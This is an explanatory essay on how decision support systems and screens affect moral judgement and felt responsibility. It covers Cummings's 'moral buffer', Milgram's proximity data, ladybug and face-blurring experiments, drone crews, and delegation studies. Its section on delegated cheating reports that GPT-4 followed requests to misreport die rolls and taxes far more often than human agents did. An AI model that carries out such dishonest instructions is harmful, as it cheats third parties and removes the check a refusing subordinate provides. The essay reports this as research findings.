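# Designing decision support systems for their effects on moral judgement, and how far user training can replace design

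## What is a moral buffer, and why is it a problem for designers?

A decision support system is a computer program that gathers information, ranks options or recommends a course of action, but leaves the formal decision to a person. Doctors use such systems to estimate a patient's chance of survival, judges in several American states consult them on the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and armed forces use them to find and rank targets. Many studies test whether these systems help people decide faster or more accurately. Fewer examine their effect on moral judgement, namely whether people who decide through a screen, on a machine's advice, feel further from those they affect and less responsible for the result. In the early 2000s the engineer Mary Cummings, who flew fighters for the US Navy before she became a professor at MIT, used the term "moral buffer" for what comes between the user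 and the act in this way.

The Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that Palantir makes for the US military, is a current example. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays an account by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson of an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but came round. As potential targets appeared on his screen, he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", though he could see little of why the software had flagged them. By Manson's figures, more than 179 data feeds flow into Maven, and its capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once the military added large language models. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions". In the targeter's case, a human did click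 to accept the targets.

This second-hand story about one soldier does not establish that he accepted a wrong target or felt less responsible for the right ones. It is useful because his behaviour has several possible explanations. He may have trusted the software too much, felt remote from the people behind the symbols, or felt that the software was responsible for the outcome. The targets may also have come too fast. Each possibility calls for a different remedy, so the terms need to be kept distinct.

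Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice without seeking or heeding contrary information. (Some writers also use the term for trusting a machine too little, but Cummings does not.) Automation bias is a fault in how people handle evidence, and someone can show it while feeling entirely responsible for the decision.

Psychological distance is how remote an event or a person feels. *Climate Change From a Distance* lists the four dimensions psychologists usually give it: when something happens, where, to whom, and whether it will happen at all. A stranger on another continent who will probably die in an hour is distant in at least three of these ways. The dimensions come from construal level theory, which holds that people represent distant things more abstractly. *From the perspective of the Construal Level Theory* adds that thinking abstractly can also make things feel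 more distant. If that is right, a display that reduces people to symbols could make them feel remote even to a user who works a few streets away.

### Cummings's argument

Cummings (2003), in *Ethical and social issues in the design of weapon control computer interfaces*, examined the Tactical Tomahawk, a navy cruise missile that an operator can redirect to a new target in mid-flight with a mouse click. She feared that a "user-friendly" interface would let people decide more quickly and with less thought for the consequences. *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004) extended this concern to highly autonomous weapons, which need a person only when the goal changes, and to swarms, where the human decision maker is even further removed. Cummings (2006) made the full argument in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, which also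 covered medical devices and any other interface through which a user can harm people. She opened with two military accidents, in which the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner and Patriot batteries hit friendly aircraft in Iraq, and argued that calling them usability failures left out the question of responsibility.

She reasons that an interface lets people act on others they do not see, from a thousand miles away or more. They know about the suffering that follows only as a concept. She cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which more people refused to give electric shocks when they could see the victim. She also cites the military writer Dave Grossman, who holds that resistance to killing falls as the distance to the target grows, and that video screens and thermal sights add a mechanical distance of their own. She grants that police officers and doctors need some emotional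 distance to do their jobs, but she objects to technology that creates it in order to make killing easier to accept. Instantly retargetable weapons also take away time to deliberate, which commanders had with older missiles because those took months of planning and could not change course after launch.

Users who are physically far away are not always remote from the consequences, though. A drone pilot on the other side of the world watches the strike through a powerful camera, and *Drones Risk and Moral Injury* argues that some of these operators are so morally engaged that the work may injure them. Cummings (2010) later wrote in *Unmanned Robotics & New Warfare* that compressed schedules and easy controls could quite possibly lead to more killing with less reflection, but that lawyers, politicians and commanders all watching the same video feed might also reach more ethical decisions. Her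 first step therefore depends on what the screen lets the user see, and designers have some say over that.

People readily treat computers as if they were persons, and Cummings argues that they may assign moral agency to a computer without noticing. She thinks this is most likely with systems that have "low observability", which act with considerable authority and give the operator little feedback. She gives the example of airline pilots who ask "What is it doing?" about their flight-management system, having come to see it as an independent agent. She also cites interviews with 29 male computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors despite their technical training.

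That evidence is too thin for the claim it has to support. Twenty-nine interviews about other people's hypothetical errors are weak evidence of how an officer feels after his own decision, and someone can blame a program for a mistake without excusing himself. A pilot's puzzled question might equally be a sign of vigilance. Cummings also doesn't distinguish between two ways of treating a machine that could have different effects. A user may see it as a fellow agent who shares the blame, or as an authority whose judgement is final. The second has become more plausible since she wrote. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, in War on the Rocks, points out that older weapons carried out a person's choice of target, whereas current targeting software produces that judgement itself, faster than anyone can question it.

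Cummings therefore concludes that users who believe the automation is in charge give up their sense of responsibility, and that the computer seems to be at fault when something goes wrong. The problem is worse in groups, because people put in less effort when they share a task. She conjectures that the interface probably becomes another member of the group, onto which everyone can shift part of the burden, and she calls for research on this. She is more certain that educated, highly trained people with the authority to approve or refuse a launch are at greater risk than the junior sailor who pushes a button on orders.

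"Accountability" here means both felt responsibility, or how far a person regards the outcome as their own doing, and formal accountability, or whether anyone can call that person to account. A machine can weaken felt responsibility without changing formal accountability, and this is usual in military targeting. Lyngaas reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions and their consequences, but puts no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI. A commander can therefore be fully answerable for a strike that he barely felt was his own choice.

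### How a moral buffer differs from moral disengagement

Cummings related her concept to the psychologist Albert Bandura's older idea of "moral disengagement", the ways people switch off self-censure so that they can do what they would otherwise condemn. In *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, Bandura (2002) argues that people ordinarily keep to their standards because they anticipate reproaching themselves, but that this self-reproach works only when something activates it. People can avoid activating it by redescribing the act, as soldiers do when they call a bombing mission "servicing the target". They can also play down their own part by pointing to an authority or to the rest of the group, ignore or distort the harm, or blame the victims and deny that they are fully human.

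Several of these routes can involve a computer. Bandura observes that harming others is easier when their suffering is out of sight and when the act is far from its effects in space and time, and he writes of "faceless electronic warfare". He also describes how dividing labour shifts attention from the meaning of a job to its details. His account of good functionaries, who feel a strong duty to their superiors and no personal responsibility for the harm they cause, applies especially well to people who work at screens. A supervisor who checked only whether such an operator followed procedures would find nothing wrong, because the operator would follow them all carefully.

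Cummings distinguishes disengagement, which people do in their own minds, from a moral buffer, which is an artifact or process outside them, such as an interface or an automated recommendation. A buffer makes it less clear who did what and can help people disengage. It might therefore affect even someone who has no wish to excuse himself. Bandura's cases include an arms dealer who said of the consequences of his trade that "you have to blank it off", whereas a planner whose screen never displays the consequences doesn't need to put them out of mind.

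This distinction is less clear in practice. Bandura counts physical remoteness among the conditions that weaken self-censure, and he says that organisations have displacement and diffusion of responsibility built into their structure, so his theory covers people's circumstances as well as their thinking. Cummings's usage also changed. By 2010 she was applying "moral buffer" to people's greater readiness to use deadly force at a distance, which is an effect on the user and no longer a property of the artifact. The 2006 sense is more useful to designers because it identifies something they can change.

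The two theories also differ in whether anyone agrees to take the responsibility that people give up. In Milgram's laboratory, as Bandura recounts it, the experimenter told people outright that he took full responsibility for what happened. Users who shift responsibility onto a computer must do so without such an assurance, or because the institution around them treats its output as authoritative. One of Cummings's two illustrations, a hospital score, depends on the institution treating the output this way.

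### The cartoon dog and the prognosis score

Cummings uses a screenshot of a missile-planning program based on Microsoft Excel to show how a single design element could contribute to a moral buffer. She explains that the user is likely to be a well-educated, mid-career officer with the authority to choose both weapons and targets. The program's help feature is a happy, cute dog. Cummings accepts that planners need a help feature, but argues that such a cheerful figure could make them more detached while they plan "certain death". She anticipates the objection that a friendly screen relieves people under heavy stress, and replies that making the task more fun is the wrong way to relieve it.

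We don't know how the dog affected planners, though Cummings's distaste for it is easy to share. She reports no comparison between planners who had the dog and planners who had a plain help menu, so we can't tell whether it changed the targets they chose, the time they took or how responsible they felt. An experienced officer may have stopped noticing it within a day. Cummings writes that the designers chose the dog, but Excel came with cartoon assistants in those years, so it may have been a default that nobody thought to remove. That would weaken the example as a criticism of one team's judgement, but it would fit her broader warning that a seemingly straightforward design decision can have ethical implications that go unnoticed.

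The other illustration is the Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE), an intensive care scoring system that, in Cummings's description, hospitals use to determine the stage of an illness at which further treatment would be futile. It predicts outcomes more reliably for groups of patients than for individuals. Even when it correctly predicts that most patients in a certain condition will die, a particular patient may survive, so somebody has to judge each case. The system's designers therefore recommended it only for consultation, not for use in a "closed loop", where the score would determine the decision without a clinician's judgement.

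Cummings describes how APACHE could still end up making life-support decisions in practice. As the system builds up a record of accurate predictions, overworked staff come to rely on it for their hardest decisions, and its guidance becomes a rule of thumb and then the default. A doctor can then tell himself that the computer, not he, decided to turn off the life support. This example is more troubling than the cartoon dog, which a designer can delete in a minute, because the shift requires no change to the software and nothing on the APACHE screen need look wrong.

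However, Cummings wrote the doctor's excuse herself. She cites no clinician who said it and no count of how often staff deferred to the score. Both illustrations show how a buffer could arise and give researchers something to test, but they don't show how often it happens or how large the effect is.

### Why the remedy is in doubt

Cummings writes that training can address automation bias, but she calls the loss of accountability and responsibility a much more difficult and ambiguous matter. To support the claim about training, she cites a US Federal Aviation Administration design standard, though in the same sentence she points to an experiment with conflicting results. She offers no data for the contrast between the two problems, but there is a plausible reason for it. When a computer gives wrong advice, other evidence can often expose the error, so an instructor can set up such cases and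 tell trainees when they have missed one. An instructor can't detect a lost sense of responsibility in the same way, because a planner who feels none might still choose correctly every time.

Her suggestions for design are modest. Lower levels of automation keep users mentally engaged, but they also create more work and reduce efficiency. Involving fewer people in a decision would make it harder for each to shift responsibility to the others. Otherwise, she expects accountability to come mostly from organisations and their policies, and she warns that even an elegant, thoughtfully designed weapons interface may become a moral buffer.

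The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) draws on Peter-Paul Verbeek's idea that artifacts are "active mediators". They shape what people perceive and do, encouraging some actions and hindering others, without determining any of them. For example, some cars will not start until the driver passes a breath test, but some drivers have beaten the device with an air pump. Likewise, a well-designed interface will not make a careless user conscientious, and users cannot excuse their carelessness by blaming a bad one. The same entry notes that distance also affects designers, who settle in advance how an automated system will decide and rarely see what happens to the people it makes decisions about.

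The entry also lists conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share, including some control over the outcome and the ability to know and consider the possible consequences. A user who does not meet these conditions may be right to feel less responsible. *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency* (2016) argues that a command system can undermine a commander's moral agency if it prevents him from finding out whether its information is true. The artillery targeter could barely see why Maven had flagged a target. If a course taught him to feel fully responsible for each click but the screen stayed the same, he would be taking responsibility for decisions he could not check. A course might be the right remedy if he had been able to see the reasons but had stopped looking at them.

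Cummings's argument leaves open whether designers can build interfaces that keep users close to the people they affect and aware that the decision is their own. It also leaves open whether training users to recognise these effects can replace better design where designers have not built such interfaces.

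## Does acting through a screen make people readier to harm?

Cummings begins her argument with distance, and her best-known evidence is Milgram's obedience experiments. In the early 1960s, Milgram told volunteers at Yale that they were helping with a study of memory. He asked them to give another man, the "learner", a stronger electric shock for each mistake, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. Cummings reports that 70% of participants refused when they could see the learner, but only 35% when he was remote and out of contact.

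Milgram's own counts differ slightly. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) checked them against the handwritten data sheets in the Yale archive for *Meta-Milgram*. Milgram brought the learner closer in four steps, with 40 participants at each step.

| Where the learner was | Went to 450 volts | Refused at some point |
|---|---|---|
| In the next room, without crying out | 26 of 40 | 35% |
| In the next room, screaming audibly | 25 of 40 | 37.5% |
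| In the same room | 16 of 40 | 60% |
| In the same room, with the participant holding his hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 70% |

The 70% refusal rate therefore belongs to the participants who had to touch the learner. When they only sat in the same room, 60% refused. Cummings's 35% is right for the most distant condition, but participants there could still hear the learner pound on the wall at 300 volts before he went silent, according to Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions*. The same table lists 100% obedience in a pilot study in which participants heard nothing from him, while Scientific American reports that almost everyone obeyed. Cummings overstated the effect of seeing the victim and could have given more weight to the effect of complete silence.

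The series also doesn't isolate the effect of sight. The counts with and without screams differ by one person. The largest change, nine people, came when the learner was in the same room, where participants could see him, hear him without a wall in between and perhaps expect to face him afterwards. The next condition added physical force, as participants had to hold his hand down. It would help designers to know which of these differences mattered, because a screen can restore sight and sound but not the rest.

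With only 40 people in each condition, some of these differences could be due to chance. Haslam and colleagues therefore combined 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants, and coded 14 features of the set-up. Holding the other features constant, they still found less obedience when the learner was closer. They warn that the experimenter often departed from his script and that many participants seem to have doubted that the situation was real. If doubt was more common when the learner was out of sight, Milgram's results would exaggerate the effect of distance.

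Milgram also ran his conditions at different times, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The psychologists Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb avoided this problem by randomly assigning 160 people to four room arrangements in a single experiment, which Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) describes. For ethical reasons they stopped at the tenth shock, which was 150 volts. Of the 80 participants who sat with the learner, 57 (71%) obeyed every instruction, compared with 70 of the 80 (88%) who did not. The experimenter's position mattered almost as much, since 69 of 80 obeyed fully when he was in the room and 59 of 80 when he was not. (These pairs add up to 127 and 128, so one of the figures must be slightly wrong.)

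In Milgram's experiments, obedience was highest when the experimenter was in the room and the learner was elsewhere. Many military operations rooms are arranged this way, with superiors nearby and targets far away. An officer there may go along with a strike because his commander is standing behind him, which a better display would not change.

### Ladybugs and blurred faces

In 2017, Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist at California State University, Northridge, and his colleagues published an experiment that added a screen, which Milgram's participants had not used. According to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*, the researchers told 317 students that they were testing a machine for killing insects, and an assistant demonstrated how it ground up ladybugs. Each student then received ten ladybugs in clear plastic capsules and was told to kill at least two and as many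 more as they liked. The machine was fake and killed no ladybugs.

Some students sat two feet from the machine, while others saw and heard it over a video link. The researchers told half of the video group that the machine was on the other side of the country. CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017), the university's announcement, gives the supposed locations as California and Virginia. Students killed more ladybugs over the video link than in the same room, but believing the machine was in Virginia rather than nearby did not significantly increase the number they killed.

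Rutchick's team concluded that psychological remoteness matters more than physical distance. This is reasonable, although a non-significant difference does not prove that physical distance is irrelevant. The students also could not perceive the extra distance, because both video groups saw the same kind of picture. The screen itself, or the absence of the machine from the room, seems to have caused the effect.

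The same laboratory repeated the experiment with a weaker result. Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026), in *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, analysed 205 students after excluding ten who had realised they were being deceived. Students in the same room killed an average of 4.37 ladybugs beyond the required two, and students on the video link killed 4.96, a difference of about half a ladybug out of a possible eight that chance could easily explain (p = 0.19). The remote students did feel less bad about the task, scoring 5.06 for negative emotion on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.91 for those in the room. By contrast, in 2017 the researchers had found a significant difference in killing but not in emotion.

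The second experiment does not refute the first. The differences were in the same direction both times, and Katz and colleagues recruited enough students to detect a moderate effect but not a small one. Their estimate is compatible with anything from a slight decrease in killing to a moderate increase. If a video link does make people kill more ladybugs, though, the effect is probably small.

To find out why remoteness softened the students' feelings, Katz and colleagues also asked whether the students had thought about the task more abstractly, given more weight to its benefits, found it less vivid or felt further away. Only the feeling of distance differed between the groups. This is weak evidence against construal level theory's idea that remoteness works by making people think abstractly, because a single question is a crude measure of abstraction. The students reported their emotions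 only after the task, so milder feelings may have led them to kill more, or they may have felt better about the task once they had got used to it.

A video link changes several things at once. *Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions* (Köbis, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2023) reports three online experiments that changed only one, by blurring people's faces. About 200 participants in each experiment played the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money, here $2, with a partner who has no say. The researchers paid out one randomly chosen round. Participants gave 14 cents less to partners with blurred photographs in the first experiment and 29 cents less in the second. In the third, the players spoke on a video call for 30 seconds while software blurred some of their faces, and participants gave 17 cents less to the blurred partners.

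The result appeared three times, once with live conversation, which makes it the most consistent finding here. It was largest in the second experiment, where each participant saw both clear and blurred photographs. The contrast may have led some participants to favour the people they could see clearly, or to guess what the researchers were looking for. The first experiment avoided this problem by showing each participant only one kind of photograph, and the effect was about half as large.

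The same participants played a second game, in which they divided $2 between their partner and the World Food Programme and could keep nothing. Blurring made no difference in the first experiment, but it led people to give more to the charity in the second and less in the third. Köbis and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation. Doctors and benefits officials who use decision support usually gain nothing personally from a harsh decision, so their position is closer to the charity game than to the dictator game, and the experiments give no consistent prediction of how blurring would affect them.

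None of these experiments comes close to a decision to kill a person. Katz and colleagues warn that killing insects in a laboratory may not involve the same psychological process as killing in war. The students in the ladybug experiment could kill as many as they liked and had little reason to choose one number over another. A soldier has orders, legal rules and usually a belief that the target is dangerous, and any of these could outweigh the effect of a screen. Someone who is convinced that a man deserves to die may not need distance to kill him. But most people are far more reluctant to kill a person than a ladybug, so distance has more reluctance to weaken. The experiments make it plausible that a screen can dull unpleasant feelings and encourage a little more selfishness, but they cannot show how much a screen affects a decision to kill someone.

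### Soldiers and drone crews

Cummings relies on Dave Grossman for evidence about soldiers. Grossman ranks ways of killing by range. In his ranking, resistance to killing is highest when the killer is close enough to use his hands or a knife. It decreases from bayonets to pistols, grenades and rifles, and is lowest for bombers and artillery. According to Cummings, Grossman reports almost no cases of people refusing to fire from far away, but a significant number in hand-to-hand combat.

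Even if the pattern is real, distance may not be the cause. A bomber crew works as a team to a fixed plan and often can't see anyone on the ground. A soldier with a bayonet is also afraid for his own life, so if he fails to attack, he may be frightened rather than reluctant to kill. Grossman also relied partly on the military writer S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only a minority of American riflemen in the Second World War fired their weapons in combat. Later historians have doubted that Marshall collected the data to support it.

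Drone crews are a more direct test of what screens do, and they fit Grossman's ranking badly because they sit further from their targets than any bomber crew but see far more. WRVO (2011) reported that crews often watched the same piece of ground in Afghanistan or Iraq for days and sometimes months. They got to know people's routines, saw them with their families, and could then be ordered to shoot. If a screen were enough to detach people from what they do, these crews should feel very little.

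Some drone operators report serious distress, though at a lower rate than returning ground troops. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2014) cites a survey of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators in which 4.3% had moderate to extreme symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), compared with 10% to 18% of personnel returning from deployment. Operators' medical records showed a rate of only 1%, which suggests that many with symptoms did not seek help or were not diagnosed. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study in which 8.2% of US Army drone operators developed PTSD within 24 months.

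Some studies find little distress. PBS's *As drone use surges pilots report high stress levels* describes an early study that found only "limited stress" from watching close-up video of people killed in strikes. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 41 Israeli drone operators, most of whom had viewed battlefield scenes. Their average scores for depression and anxiety were below the cut-offs for a diagnosis, but the group was small, and a few people can be badly affected even when the average is low.

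Ground troops are a poor comparison group for judging the effect of a screen. They see death at close range, but they are also in danger themselves, and fear for one's own life is a common cause of PTSD. Xue and colleagues point out that some distressed operators may not qualify for the diagnosis because they were never under direct threat. Pilots of manned aircraft are a better comparison because they also kill from a distance. Truthdig's *Stress Disorders and Drone Pilots* reports that the Armed Forces Health Surveillance Center, a US military body, found mental health problems at the same rate in drone pilots as in pilots of manned aircraft deployed in the Middle East. By that measure, working through a screen made no difference to the drone pilots' mental health.

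In *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria*, Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2019) surveyed 715 US Air Force drone personnel who had witnessed at least one traumatic event in real time. Of these, 6.15% met the symptom criteria for PTSD. People were more likely to meet them if they had been involved in more events in which bystanders died, and if they felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's death. Distressed people may judge themselves more harshly in retrospect, so the guilt could partly result from the symptoms. Even so, some people thousands of miles from a strike feel partly responsible for the deaths.

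Xue and colleagues add that crews who carry out strikes report more guilt and brooding than crews who only watch, although the two groups may have similar rates of diagnosed PTSD. If the difference in guilt and brooding is real, the distress comes from taking part in the killing as well as from seeing the images.

These surveys weaken the claim that a screen turns killing into a video game, but they don't directly show whether people become readier to harm. They count symptoms, and a crew member can fire every time he is told to and still suffer for it afterwards. None of these studies compared how often crews declined or questioned a strike with how often soldiers or pilots did so in similar circumstances. The survey figures also may not apply to other people working through a screen, because a colonel who co-wrote the research that WRVO reported said the Air Force tried to recruit emotionally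 well-adjusted "family people" for the job.

### What an interface controls

A drone operator and someone planning a cruise missile strike may be equally far from the people they kill, but the operator may have watched a man play with his children, while the planner may have only a set of coordinates. "Distance" covers at least four things that can differ between them, and designers control only some of these.

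Physical distance is mostly outside a designer's control, because the weapon and the organisation determine where the user sits. It may also matter less than people assume once a screen is in place, as the students with the machine in Virginia suggest. A user and his tools can also be in different places. Nagel and Waldmann, in *On having very long arms*, found that people thought someone had a stronger duty to help victims when his means of helping were near them, even if he himself was always far away. Their experiments concern duties to help, and harm may work differently. But a drone circling above a village is close to the people there even when its pilot is far away, and a display could make the pilot more or less aware of that closeness.

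Designers have the most influence over visual detail. The blurring experiments changed only the face, and people became less generous. A targeting display goes further by replacing a person with a symbol. Even if removing a face makes people more selfish, adding one would not necessarily improve a user's decisions.

Knowledge of the affected person may have a larger effect than the quality of the picture. In one condition, Milgram used learners who were friends or relatives of the participants, and only 3 of 20 participants went to 450 volts. Webber (2014), in *The Role of Target “Humanness” on Killing*, made insects seem more or less human while keeping them at the same distance. People killed more insects, and in two of the four studies reported less guilt, when the insects seemed less human. People care much more about friends, and much less about insects, than about anyone they are likely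 to see on a screen, but both results suggest that what people know or believe about victims affects how they treat them.

A designer can show information about a target only if the organisation has collected it, and that information doesn't always encourage restraint. A file that lists the attacks a man has carried out would probably make it easier to strike him, and one that shows his family might make it harder. Waytz and Gray (2018) reviewed research on whether online technology reduces empathy and found most of the evidence inconclusive. They proposed that the effect depends on whether the technology gives people a deeper understanding of what others think and feel. If they are right, a sharp video of a stranger walking to his car may do little to increase empathy, because it shows almost nothing of what he thinks or feels.

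The length of exposure depends more on the mission and the shift pattern than on the display. It is also the least studied of the four, as none of these experiments varied it, and the longest contact in the blurring study was the 30-second call. In the drone surveys it is hard to separate from overwork. Chappelle and colleagues found PTSD symptoms were more common among those who worked 51 hours or more a week, but long hours mean lost sleep as well as more time watching. Still, an interface can shorten exposure by speeding up the work. The drone crews had weeks to get to know the people they watched, but a sharper picture of each target would not have given that time to the artillery targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept".

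## How does handing part of a decision to a machine change conduct and felt responsibility?

Seeing people through a screen is different from letting a machine share the decision. The students on Rutchick's video link decided for themselves how many ladybugs to kill, whereas the artillery targeter accepted targets that software had picked. People can also hand over part of a decision by setting a goal and leaving a program to work out how to reach it, or by using a system that removes every option it classes as unsafe. Most experiments on these arrangements measure either how people behave or how responsible they feel, but not both. The distinction matters because someone can feel blameless while doing a job well, or feel fully responsible and still cheat.

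### Cheating with a die and a dial

Researchers often study dishonesty by asking participants to report a die roll and paying them more for higher numbers. Hundreds of studies have used this task, and cheating in it predicts behaviour such as dodging fares on public transport. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had a machine make the report on the participant's behalf. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which totalled 35, and earned one cent per point reported, so honest reports paid 35 cents and reporting ten sixes paid 60.

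In Study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program through one of three interfaces. Study 2, with 801 people, was the same except that people in the three delegation groups could choose to report the rolls themselves. About half did, and the delegation figures for Study 2 exclude them. The two studies had almost identical results.

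| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each result | About 95% |
| A program following rules | Specified what to report for each number on the die | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports: honest, partly dishonest or all sixes | About 50% |
| A program pursuing a goal | Set a seven-notch dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

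The margins of error around the four figures do not overlap in either study, so this is stronger evidence than the ladybug experiments that a design choice can change moral conduct. However, the sums of money were tiny and no lives were at stake.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to plausible deniability. People like to think of themselves as honest, and part of what deters them from cheating is having to admit to it. To cheat, someone who writes rules must tell the machine to report a one as a six. Someone who picks training data only chooses an example, and someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to mention a false report. This resembles the euphemisms Bandura describes, except that here the interface supplies them.

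Honesty fell from 95% to 75% under explicit rules, a drop that the researchers had not expected and that deniability does not explain. People who write rules may cheat more because they decide only once whether to lie, whereas people who report each roll must decide every time. Or people may find it easier to cheat when a machine makes the false statement, even if they dictated it exactly. The experiment can't separate these explanations. If the second is right, some of the effect would remain even with a very clear interface.

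The figure for the dial needs more caution than the others. Only one of the seven settings counted as honest, so random choices would have made about 14% of participants appear honest, which is close to the actual result. Participants were not choosing at random, however. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, between a third and a half of those who cheated did so to the fullest extent, and the main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported. But some people who chose a middle setting may have thought it a legitimate compromise, as it is on many real controls. The researchers got similar results with the labels "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", neither of which mentions lying.

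The dial may therefore have made cheating harder to recognise as well as easier to deny. The difference would matter to a court, because someone who misunderstood the control is less guilty than someone who used it as an excuse. Designers have reason to avoid such a control in either case.

The participants in Study 2 also didn't seem to be trying to avoid responsibility. The researchers had predicted that more people would delegate when the interface was vague, but about half delegated whichever interface they had. A vague interface may therefore affect people who had no particular wish to shift responsibility to a machine.

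### Is it the machine or the interface?

Participants in these two studies either delegated to a program or did not delegate at all, so the results cannot show whether a human assistant would have had the same effect. In Study 3, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for both a person and a chatbot. By the participants' own classification, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, which is close to the rate with explicit rules. There was no clear evidence that participants asked for more cheating from the chatbot than from the person (p = 0.12).

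The researchers then tried a task closer to ordinary life, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their income for a 35% tax that would go to the Red Cross. On average, they intended a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a person to declare 85%. The difference was statistically reliable but small, and independent readers of the instructions could not detect it. What an interface lets people leave unsaid seems to affect their conduct much more than whether they are instructing a machine or a person.

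People delegated selfish decisions to other people before they could delegate them to software. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment on dividing money in which participants tended to choose the human agents who would give away the least. In the paper's own experiment, however, delegating to artificial agents made participants more cooperative. They were playing a game in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, so generosity also protected the giver. Delegation may make it easier to pursue whatever the situation rewards.

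Zoe Rahwan, who led the die-roll research with Köbis, told the Max Planck Society that AI "creates a convenient moral distance between people and their actions". Participants who turned the dial knew as much about who would lose money as those who wrote rules, but they did not have to spell out what they were doing. This distance differs from the psychological distance in the ladybug and blurring experiments, and showing participants a victim's face would not necessarily have changed it.

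Using a machine made a larger difference to whether instructions were followed. When people asked for maximum cheating, human agents complied 42% of the time in the die-roll task and 26% of the time in the tax task, even though they earned a bonus for following instructions. GPT-4, the language model in the main comparison, complied 93% and 61% of the time. Developers have since replaced the models in these experiments, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. But a human subordinate's refusal gives the person in charge a reason to reconsider, and that check is lost when a program simply complies.

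Like the dictator game, these tasks offered participants a personal gain that doctors and officials rarely have. Participants also gave instructions to a machine, while most users of decision support systems receive recommendations from one. They were probably most like the people who configure such systems. An official who decides how aggressively a program should flag benefit fraud is choosing a similar setting, and may never have to state how many innocent claimants he is prepared to accuse.

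### Overseers with one option

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) reversed the arrangement by having the machine restrict the person. They asked 274 people to oversee a simulated autonomous delivery drone in ten short videos. Each time the drone ran into trouble, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out any actions it had classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group.

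In the first nine videos, the AI never removed the right action. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so all participants experienced a failure before rating their responsibility. Those with only one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had understood the situation less well. The difference between having two options and having six was not significant, but the sample was only large enough to detect a medium-sized effect.

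This suggests that a system can remove many bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as it leaves them something to decide. Faas and colleagues warn designers against exploiting this with "pseudo-choices". If one of the two remaining options is obviously useless, the user may feel involved without having real influence. In their study, participants could always reject every action, but doing so could not save the drone, and participants did it in fewer than 2% of decisions.

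Cummings would expect the lost responsibility to pass to the computer, but it is unclear whether it did. Faas and colleagues say in their summary that participants' responsibility ratings for the AI and its developer did not differ between groups. Yet their results include a significant difference in the AI's ratings between people with one option and people with six. The developer's ratings stayed about the same.

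People with one option may also have been right to feel less responsible, since they lacked the control over the outcome that most accounts of moral responsibility require. The doctor in Cummings's example, who says that the computer turned off the life support, has a weaker excuse because he could have overruled the score.

Someone who is not at fault for a particular crash can still have obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that responsibility can mean fault for a past event or a duty to do something in the future. An overseer who discovers he has only one button might bear no blame for pressing it but still have a duty to report that his oversight is a formality. A questionnaire about who caused the crash would not show whether he recognised that duty.

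### Blaming the computer

Cummings supported her claim about blaming computers with interviews from *It's the Computer's Fault* (Friedman and Millett, 1995). The interviewers asked 29 students about a computer that gives a cancer patient too much radiation and another that rejects a qualified job applicant. Most (83%) thought that computers could make decisions or have intentions, but only 21%, about six students, consistently blamed the computer for the errors.

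The students' reasons weaken Cummings's case further. When they blamed a computer, 96% of their justifications referred to its part in the events that led to the harm, whereas 80% of their justifications for blaming people referred to failures such as negligence. They may have blamed the computer much as a driver blames faulty brakes, without thinking that it had done anything morally wrong. Friedman and Millett also varied whether the computer worked alone, under a hospital orderly with little authority, or under the attending physician, but this did not significantly change how the students judged the computer.

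More recent experiments ask people about their own part in an outcome. Psychologists call the experience of controlling an action and its effects the "sense of agency". They measure it by asking people directly or by using "intentional binding", an illusion in which people perceive the interval between a voluntary act and its result as shorter than it is. Many researchers treat a shorter perceived interval as a sign that the person felt in control before having time to reflect.

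Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, used both measures with 50 people playing an online game. The player pressed a key, a computer voice announced "left" or "right", and a ghost moved in that direction to win or lose points. Players perceived the interval between the key press and the voice as shorter than it was, but not the interval between the voice and the movement. When asked directly, however, they mostly said they had caused the movement if they had chosen its direction, and mostly said they had not if they had pressed the space bar and the computer had picked a direction at random.

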